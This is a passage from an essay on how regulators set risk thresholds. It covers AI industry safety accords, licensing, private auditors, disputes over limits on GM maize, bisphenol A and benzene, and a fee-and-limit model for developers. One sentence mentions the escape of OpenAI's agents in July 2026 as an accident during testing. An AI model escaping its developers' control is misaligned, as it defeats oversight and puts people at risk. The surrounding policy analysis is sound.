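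Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The signatories wrote that it might make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball took the accord to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the accord a positive step in many ways but said it left other questions unanswered.

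The accord adds to the companies' earlier policies by committing all six to outside scrutiny and a board committee. But it doesn't commit them to stating a risk tolerance, an area where SaferAI had given every company a low score.

### Companies that ask for more restraint

By the autumn of 2026, leaders of several AI companies supported restraints on their own industry, although the usual picture of regulation is that government wants less risk and industry wants more freedom. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, the essay proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating with other countries. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators whatever other companies did. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the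 same, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed the essay. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules.

ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, citing Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. A company that can delay its own model may reasonably see no need for a rule that delays everyone's, but Meta's delay doesn't stop a rival from going ahead.

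The White House summit that produced the accord followed these calls to slow down. The accord adopted something like Amodei's first step, outside auditors, and has the companies meet regularly to update their safety standards, but it contains no commitment to slow down.

The state laws give little support to the reasonable suspicion that large companies ask for regulation because they can afford it and their smaller competitors can't. The costs fall mainly on the large companies, which are best able to use regulation against others. In California, for example, a company with revenue of $100 million that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ calculations must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but it doesn't need a safety framework, because that duty applies only above $500 million in revenue.

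Competition may be a better explanation, since a common rule would also slow a company's rivals. If so, a company can sincerely want a strict law and still refuse to follow the same rules voluntarily. It can also support restraint in general but oppose any threshold that its next model would fail.

### Licences, large companies and private auditors

Licensing would move the decision furthest from developers. A company would need a regulator's approval before releasing a model, as Boeing does for a new type of airliner. Its main attraction is that the developer would have to show that the model was safe enough, and a body that earns nothing from the release would judge whether the developer had done so.

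The obvious drawback of a licensing review is delay. If a model would save 500 lives a year by speeding up medical research, a three-month review would mean about 125 more deaths. If the review is meant to catch models that would help cause an attack killing 10,000 people, it is worth the delay only if it has at least a 1 in 80 chance of preventing such an attack. Regulators who thought the chance was 1 in 10 would insist on the review, and those who thought it was 1 in 10,000 would scrap it. Both groups could find experts who agreed with them, as is true of most estimates of AI risk.

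A licensing body would also need a threshold and enough experts to apply it. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a shortage of technical expertise in government. The FAA copes by letting manufacturers' employees do much of the certification, and an AI regulator might have to do the same. A licence to release a model would come too late to prevent an accident during training or testing, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

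Like a licensing law, New York's amended act bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the regulator's costs. But the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not how dangerous its models are, so the requirement is closer to business registration than to safety certification.

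Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large AI companies instead of particular models. The rules could apply, for example, to companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing. They compare this with financial services and insurance, where products change quickly and American law often regulates the firm. In their view, much of the danger comes from what a company does as a whole, including things that no measurement of a finished model would reveal, such as how it guards its secrets and whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems.

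This design would work well for o1-mini, because it would cover OpenAI whatever the size of its models. A law based on computation also has to say whether to count the computation used to generate training data for other models, or used in training runs that fail and are restarted. This design would avoid those questions, because spending is easier to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

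The proposal's weakness is that it could miss a small company with a dangerous model, the case that worried Newsom. If training gets cheaper, or one company's secrets leak, a firm well below the spending threshold might build something that deserves more scrutiny than a large company's latest chatbot. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim that their approach should replace every other kind of rule, and they leave open what the covered companies would have to do. Their proposal identifies whom to regulate much better than SB 1047 did, but somebody would still have to decide how much risk those companies may create.

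Under private verification, independent firms would do the checking. These firms can usually pay technical staff more than a government can, and several could compete to develop better tests. The experts surveyed in 2024 strongly favoured such outside checks. The Illinois law and the White House accord both use private verification.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objected to the Illinois bill, arguing that no credible system of independent AI auditors yet exists, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). That was probably true at the time, but few people will start an auditing firm before anyone has to hire one. The first audits come almost 18 months after the signing, which gives new firms some time to form, and the accord should add to the demand for them.

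A harder problem is that the developer hires the auditor. Illinois forbids them from having a financial interest in each other, but an auditor that hopes to keep a client still has a reason not to upset it. The developer only has to publish a "high-level summary" of the audit, so outsiders will have trouble telling a strict auditor from a lenient one. A state could reduce the problem by approving the auditors itself, paying them from a common fund and withdrawing approval from any that missed serious failures. It could also set the level of risk they check for, so that these private firms would enforce a public threshold instead of the developer's own.

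## Why regulated parties dispute thresholds

Regulated parties have objected to almost every threshold. Most companies would gain from a looser limit whether or not the current one is reasonable, so a regulator learns little from an objection alone. The regulator learns more by asking what the company disputes, since different disputes need different evidence.

| What the objector disputes | Example | What could settle it |
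|---|---|---|
| The estimate of the risk | Fouchier's claim that his laboratory was far less likely to start a pandemic than Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated | Accident records, tests and trials |
| The baseline | AI developers' argument that withholding a model is pointless if a rival's model gives the same help | Trials that compare people who have the product with people who have only the alternatives |
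| The value of benefits and costs | The oil industry's complaint that a lower benzene limit would cost about $100 million for each death prevented | Records of what companies spent and how many people fell ill |
| Consistency with other accepted risks | Boeing's request to sell the 737 MAX 7 with a fault that larger 737s already had | A comparison of both risks over the same period |
| The regulator's authority | Meta's complaint that the EU's code of practice went far beyond the AI Act | The text of the law, as a court reads it |

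Evidence seldom settles the whole dispute. Records can show what a precaution cost, but somebody still has to decide how much a life is worth. A trial can measure how much a chatbot helps people beyond what they could find on the internet, but not whether the internet is the right comparison. Asking a regulator to be consistent can also backfire. If the MAX 7 was as dangerous as the larger aircraft, the FAA could have been consistent by grounding both instead of allowing both.

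A company may also dispute one point because it can't win on another. Since the cotton dust ruling, for example, an American company that mainly objects to the cost of a workplace limit has had a reason to attack the risk estimate instead. In such cases, better science may do little to end the dispute.

### A company that sided with the official experts

Companies that object to a limit often claim that official experts have exaggerated the risk. In the maize 1507 dispute, however, the company relied on the official experts, while politicians hesitated to approve the crop.

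In July 2001 Pioneer Hi-Bred, an American seed company, applied through Spain for permission to sell European farmers a maize seed it had genetically modified to resist insects. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses the risks of such crops, and the European Commission and the member states decide whether to allow them. According to the General Court (2013), the EU court that later heard the case, EFSA found no evidence in January 2005 that the maize was likely to harm people, animals or the environment, and confirmed this in 2006 and 2008.

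Some governments still objected. In February 2009 national representatives voted on a draft approval, but neither supporters nor opponents reached a qualified majority (a count that gives larger countries more votes). The law then required the Commission to send the proposal "without delay" to the Council, where ministers vote. More than four years later, the Commission had not done so.

Pioneer sued. The Commission argued that it had needed time to consider its options, that new commissioners were about to take office, and that a decision on one crop might prejudge a wider debate about modified crops. The court rejected these arguments, noting that the Commission had approved a modified potato in March 2010. In September 2013 the court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act and could not put off the decision by repeatedly asking EFSA for new opinions.

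Pioneer relied on expert advice selectively, though. In 2011 and 2012 EFSA updated its advice, and the Commission asked the company to change its monitoring plan and propose measures to protect butterflies and moths that the maize was not meant to kill. Pioneer refused, saying that its application already did what EFSA recommended. The court held that the law gave the Commission no power to demand the changes or to stop the procedure without them, but it did not decide whether Pioneer's claim was true. According to a parliamentary question (European Parliament, 2013), EFSA had acknowledged leaving out the possible risks from the maize's tolerance of herbicides.

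Ministers finally voted in February 2014. Mcmanus (2014) reported in *New GM corn gets controversial EU go-ahead* that 19 of the 28 governments opposed the maize but had only 210 of the 260 votes needed to block it. Five supported it and four abstained, including Germany, which had previously opposed it. The health commissioner, Tonio Borg, told ministers that EFSA had cleared the maize six times and that abstaining was in effect a vote in favour. He also argued for consistency, noting that the EU had banned certain insecticides after EFSA found that they harmed bees.

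Borg said the Commission now had no option but to approve the maize. Agence Europe reported in *TC1507 genetically modified maize* (2014) that the Council's and the Commission's lawyers read the voting procedure differently. The Commission did not give final approval. It held two more votes in 2017, again without a qualified majority, and the application was still pending in November 2024, according to Meunier's *Through its silence, the European Commission has been keeping Mon810 maize authorised* (2024). Greens/EFA, a group in the European Parliament, argued in *GM maize for cultivation* (2017) that most governments' votes against the proposal were reason enough to withdraw it.

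The Commission treated imports of the same maize very differently. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2452* (European Commission, 2017) renewed permission to sell food and animal feed made from it. EFSA's opinion was again favourable, and governments had again failed to reach a qualified majority either way. The European Commission (2018) told Parliament that it had followed every step the law required. Growing a crop raises environmental questions that eating it doesn't, but EFSA had answered those in Pioneer's favour too. The Commission was probably more worried about public opposition to growing the maize in Europe.

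Pioneer was right that it was owed a decision, but a favourable risk assessment did not entitle it to approval. EFSA's job was to estimate the risk. A government can accept that a risk is small and still refuse it because it sees little benefit in the product. Until 2015, however, a country that banned an approved crop was expected under EU law to justify the ban by risks to health or the environment, so governments with other reasons had to argue about the science. After the 2013 ruling, the Commission agreed to reopen talks on letting countries ban crops on other grounds, according to FoodNavigator's *European Union moves toward GM corn approval* (2013). The law changed in 2015, and Meunier reports that by the end of that year 18 of today's member states had excluded all or part of their territory from the permission to grow MON810, the only modified crop that Europe's farmers may grow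 commercially.

Pioneer's motives are not obvious. After twelve years of trying to get the maize approved, the company had not decided whether to sell the seed in Europe, according to Scientific American's *EU Prepares New Draft GMO Maize Cultivation Approval*. It may have cared as much about establishing that the Commission had to decide as about this crop.

### Whether interest shapes judgment

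For *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992), the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues Nancy Kraus and Torbjörn Malmfors surveyed 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology and 262 members of the public. Toxicologists in industry tended to see chemicals as less dangerous than those in universities and government did. Slovic and colleagues later found a similar gap in Canada and Britain.

Ignorance can't easily explain the gap, since all these people were trained in the same science. But a survey taken at one time can't show whether working for a chemical company makes people less worried about chemicals, or whether less worried people are more willing to work for one. The toxicologists also disagreed sharply about how well animal experiments predict harm to people. When the science leaves that much room for judgment, an expert can lean towards an employer's view without saying anything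 colleagues would call false.

Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes found a much stronger pattern in their 2005 review of 115 published animal studies of low doses of bisphenol A, a chemical used in hard plastics and the linings of food cans. Of the 104 government-funded studies, 94 reported a significant effect, while none of the 11 industry-funded studies did. If each industry study had also had a 90 percent chance of finding an effect, the probability that all 11 would miss it would be far below one in a billion.

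So chance isn't the explanation, but the industry scientists weren't necessarily dishonest. Bisphenol A imitates the hormone oestrogen, and vom Saal and Hughes pointed out that many of the studies that found no effect had used a strain of rat that responds poorly to oestrogen. A scientist can choose that strain in good faith, report the results accurately and still give the company the answer it wants. University researchers have incentives too, because an effect is easier to publish than the lack of one, and vom Saal's own laboratory had produced some of the early evidence of harm. The comparison is good evidence that funding and results are correlated, but it can't show by itself which group was closer to the truth.

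Experts without a commercial stake also disagree about bisphenol A. In April 2023 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) cut the daily dose it considers safe by a factor of 20,000. Germany's federal risk assessment institute objected and proposed a limit 1,000 times higher than EFSA's new one. Both are public bodies, so removing industry money from the research would not have ended the dispute.

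A regulator can limit the influence of a company's interests by fixing the test method before anyone knows the result. If the rules specify the strain of rat, the doses and the number of animals, the company has fewer ways to influence the outcome. The American committee that recommended written inference guidelines in 1983 did so for a similar reason. Fixing the method works less well for a new technology, because nobody yet knows which tests are sensitive enough.

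Interest doesn't always favour a looser limit, either, as the AI developers who ask for stricter common rules show.

### When the objectors are right

An objection can still be right. Companies often complain that a rule will be ruinously expensive, and regulators can check such forecasts after the rule takes effect. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts with later estimates for 28 rules, most of them American. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three.

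Most of these forecasts came from government agencies, so they provide little evidence about whether companies exaggerate costs. For EPA and OSHA rules, forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution reduction were often accurate, and when they were wrong, they were too low about as often as too high. Forecasts of total cost were too high largely because the rules achieved less than the agencies had expected.

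Suppose an agency expects 1,000 factories to install a $1 million filter each, preventing 100 deaths in total. Only 600 do, because some factories close and others ignore the rule. The total cost is $600 million, far below the forecast of $1 billion, but the filters prevent only 60 deaths. The cost per death prevented is still $10 million, as predicted, so a company that objected to the rule because of that figure was right about the figure.

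Companies sometimes overestimate the cost of a limit in good faith, because they can only base their forecasts on methods they already know. Harrington and colleagues found that forecasts of unit costs were consistently too high for rules that used economic incentives, such as permits that companies can trade. These rules reward companies for finding cheaper ways to comply, and companies found some that nobody had predicted.

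The best-known argument that regulators go too far is *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) by Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice. Breyer described a toxic waste site in New Hampshire that was already mostly clean. One company went to court over the last part of the cleanup, which meant burning soil at a cost of about $9.3 million. Burning it would have raised the number of days a year on which children could eat small amounts of the soil without significant harm from 70 to 245. But the site was a swamp where no children played, and nobody seemed likely to build on it.

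Breyer thought such cases were common because an agency with a single mission tends to pursue it past the point where the money would do more good elsewhere. The swamp is a convincing example, but he chose it to make that point, so it can't show how often the problem occurs. Breyer also relied on tables of the cost per life saved by various federal rules. Law professor Lisa Heinzerling later showed that many of the most extravagant rules in such tables had never taken effect. In 1989 the EPA itself declined to order extravagant controls on benzene from ethylbenzene and styrene plants. An objection that a limit targets a tiny risk should therefore be answered by examining that limit, rather than by citing a general belief that agencies are too cautious or not cautious enough.

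### The party that knows most

A regulator usually needs information from the objector to check an objection. A manufacturer, for example, knows the design, the test results and the price of each safeguard, and it gains if the regulator underestimates the risk or overestimates the price of the safeguards. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) base their advice on AI regulation partly on this problem. They assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but have incentives that differ from the public interest, while regulators lack expertise and information. They recommend starting with broad principles, watching closely how developers apply them, and adding more specific rules as regulators learn.

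Close oversight helps, but the regulator still has to decide when to believe the developer. An honest developer can still rely on a mistaken assumption, as Boeing may have done when it expected pilots to control the 737 MAX. Koh and Sanguanmoo proposed a fixed fee with a hard limit on development. This rule works even if the regulator believes nothing the developer reports, but it depends on several assumptions.

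In the model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and a developer and a regulator start with the same estimate of the chance that it is beneficial. The developer can take the technology to any level up to some maximum, but can't go back, because people can't unlearn how to build something. Along the way, the developer may privately learn more about the dangers. Both sides want to go further when they are more confident that the technology is beneficial, and with the same information the developer never wants to stop before the regulator does. The regulator can charge the developer according to how far it takes the technology, but not according to whether the technology turns out to be harmful, because the harm might appear decades later or cost more than the company could pay.

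The regulator also doesn't know what the developer will learn, or how quickly. It therefore finds the worst result each possible rule could produce, however the learning goes, and picks the rule whose worst result is best.

In an invented example, taking a technology to level *L* is worth *L* billion dollars each to the developer and the public if the technology is beneficial. If it is harmful, the developer loses 0.75 × *L*² billion dollars and the public loses twice as much. Both sides start out 90 percent confident that it is beneficial. The developer's expected gain is then 0.9*L* − 0.075*L*², which is highest at level 6. The public's expected gain is 0.9*L* − 0.15*L*², which is highest at level 3. The table gives the levels each side would choose if its confidence changed.

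| Chance that the technology is beneficial | Level the regulator would choose | Level the developer would choose |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 90% (the starting estimate) | 3 | 6 |
| 91% | 3.4 | 6.7 |
| 95% | 6.3 | 12.7 |

In this example, Koh and Sanguanmoo's rule sets the limit at 4, the level that maximises the sum of the two expected gains. The fee equals the developer's expected gain from reaching that limit, $2.4 billion, so on the starting estimate the developer is just willing to take part.

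If early tests reduce the developer's confidence to 80 percent, it will want to stop at level 2.7 without being told to. The regulator would have preferred an even earlier stop, so it welcomes the decision. The fee doesn't affect the developer's choice, because the developer has already paid it and owes nothing more for continuing.

Good news from the developer is harder for the regulator to use. At 95 percent confidence, both would want to go past level 4, but at 91 percent only the developer would. The developer would claim 95 percent in either case, and the regulator couldn't tell the difference. The rule therefore stops the developer at level 4 whatever it claims. The regulator benefits from the developer's private knowledge when it leads the developer to stop, without having to ask for a report.

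A tax that rises steadily with the level of development lacks this protection, though it might seem gentler. A developer that is just confident enough to pay for the next step keeps going, perhaps long after the regulator would have stopped. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator's losses can then grow without limit.

If the developer has good grounds for 95 percent confidence, a hard limit that stops it at level 4 instead of 6.3 costs the public about $0.4 billion in expected benefits, and costs the developer more. The regulator moves the limit only when it learns something for itself, so a developer that wants a higher limit would do better to help the regulator run its own tests than to send it reassuring reports.

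The hardest assumption to accept is that both sides start from the same estimate of the risk. If they had started at 80 percent instead of 90, the limit in the example would be about 1.8 instead of 4, so people who disagree about the initial risk will disagree about the limit. Some other assumptions matter less, since a fee with a hard limit remains the best rule even if the regulator knows only a range of values for the developer's gains and losses. But the regulator must be able to measure the level of development. For AI, Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest measuring it by the computation used in training, the same rough measure that triggers the European rules. Their model also has a single developer, so it doesn't cover a rival that keeps developing outside the regulator's reach.

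### Whether disagreement makes a rule less legitimate

The model assumes that the regulator has the right to impose a limit, but some objectors dispute this. Moss (2024), in *Digital Regulation and Questions of Legitimacy*, follows the political theorist Jane Mansbridge in separating two kinds of legitimacy, both of which come in degrees. A rule has perceived legitimacy if people regard it as rightful, and normative legitimacy if there are good reasons to regard it as rightful.

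When a company rejects a rule, the rule loses some perceived legitimacy. This matters in practice because a regulator depends on the companies it regulates for information and everyday compliance. Moss quotes Ofcom, the British communications regulator, which expects firms to support a rule more readily if they see it as fair and effective. But a company can resent a well-justified rule or welcome a bad one, so its opinion doesn't settle whether the rule is normatively legitimate.

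According to the argument from public justification, a government may force people to obey a rule only if it can give them reasons they could accept. Since every threshold depends partly on value judgments, a regulator that imposes its own judgments makes other people live by values they may reasonably reject. Regulated parties have to obey the rule, so the regulator owes them a justification too. On this view, the rule is less legitimate if they can't accept that justification.

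A virologist who could lose five years of funding under a rule that nobody can interpret has a serious complaint, even if the research is dangerous. But a rule can't depend on people's actual agreement, because any company could then cancel it by objecting. Its reasons must be ones that people could accept if they were also willing to consider other people's interests. A company's objection may reveal a bad reason, but a reason isn't bad just because a company objects to it.

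One reply to the objectors is the legal principle that nobody should be the judge in their own case. A company that judges whether a limit is justified has a financial stake in the answer. The principle is sound, but it applies to regulators as well. Fingleton complained that the British system punishes nuclear regulators for failure and can't reward them for success, which gives them a personal reason to be too cautious. The Commission had political reasons to delay a decision on maize 1507. The principle therefore supports having an independent body, such as a court, review both the company's claims and the regulator's, but it doesn't show that the regulator is right.

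Another reply is that the people who bear the risk have a stronger claim than the company that creates it. A strict limit costs the company money, but a lax one may kill a neighbour, whom nobody can compensate afterwards. If public justification requires a government to justify its rules to everyone they affect, the government must justify a lax limit to the people the limit leaves in danger, just as it must justify a strict one to the company.

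This seems to me the stronger reply, but it also has limitations. Patients who would benefit from a new drug or an AI model also have a claim, and some of them may die if the limit is strict. Workers at a chemical plant may bear most of the risk and still prefer a looser limit to losing their jobs. Regulators also cannot give everyone at risk a veto. If a plant has 10,000 neighbours and each is independently 99.9 percent likely to agree to it, the chance that all of them agree is only about 1 in 22,000.

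A right to be heard is much easier to defend than a veto, for companies and neighbours alike. A company with this right can see the evidence against it, submit its own, get a reasoned answer and challenge the decision in court. Under a veto, the rule would not apply until the company agreed. Pioneer had a right to be heard and to get a decision, but the General Court did not hold that it had a right to sell its maize. The court reasoned that if companies couldn't sue when the Commission failed to make a proposal, the Commission could block a final decision indefinitely and leave them with nothing to challenge.

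The proper answer depends on the objection. If a company shows that the regulator has misread the accident records, the regulator should correct the estimate. If the company thinks the regulator has put too high a price on a life, the regulator should explain its choice but doesn't have to persuade the company.

A company with enough money can turn its right to be heard into something close to a veto by submitting study after study and appealing every decision, because the old limit stays in force meanwhile. The stricter benzene limit took effect nine years late. A deadline for objections would help. Where the possible harm is severe and irreversible, a regulator could also enforce the new limit while the courts consider the challenge. A company that turned out to be right would then have lost money by complying, so early enforcement would be hard to defend for a small risk.

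The right is also worth more to companies than to most people. A chemical manufacturer can pay toxicologists and lawyers to take part in a consultation, but the plant's neighbours usually can't. Moss warns that features thought to make digital regulation effective, such as technical expertise and close cooperation with industry, can widen the gap between regulators and the public and make it easier for companies to capture the regulator. He wants people outside the industry to be able to test the regulator's reasons and help shape them, rather than leaving the decision to experts alone or to politicians acting for a passive public.

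Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected the bodies that write technical standards to strongly influence which AI risks Europe accepts in practice. If they are right, a regulator's public hearing may come too late, because the committee that wrote the standard will already have made many of the value judgments. People who bear the risk would need a place on that committee, and probably money for their own experts.
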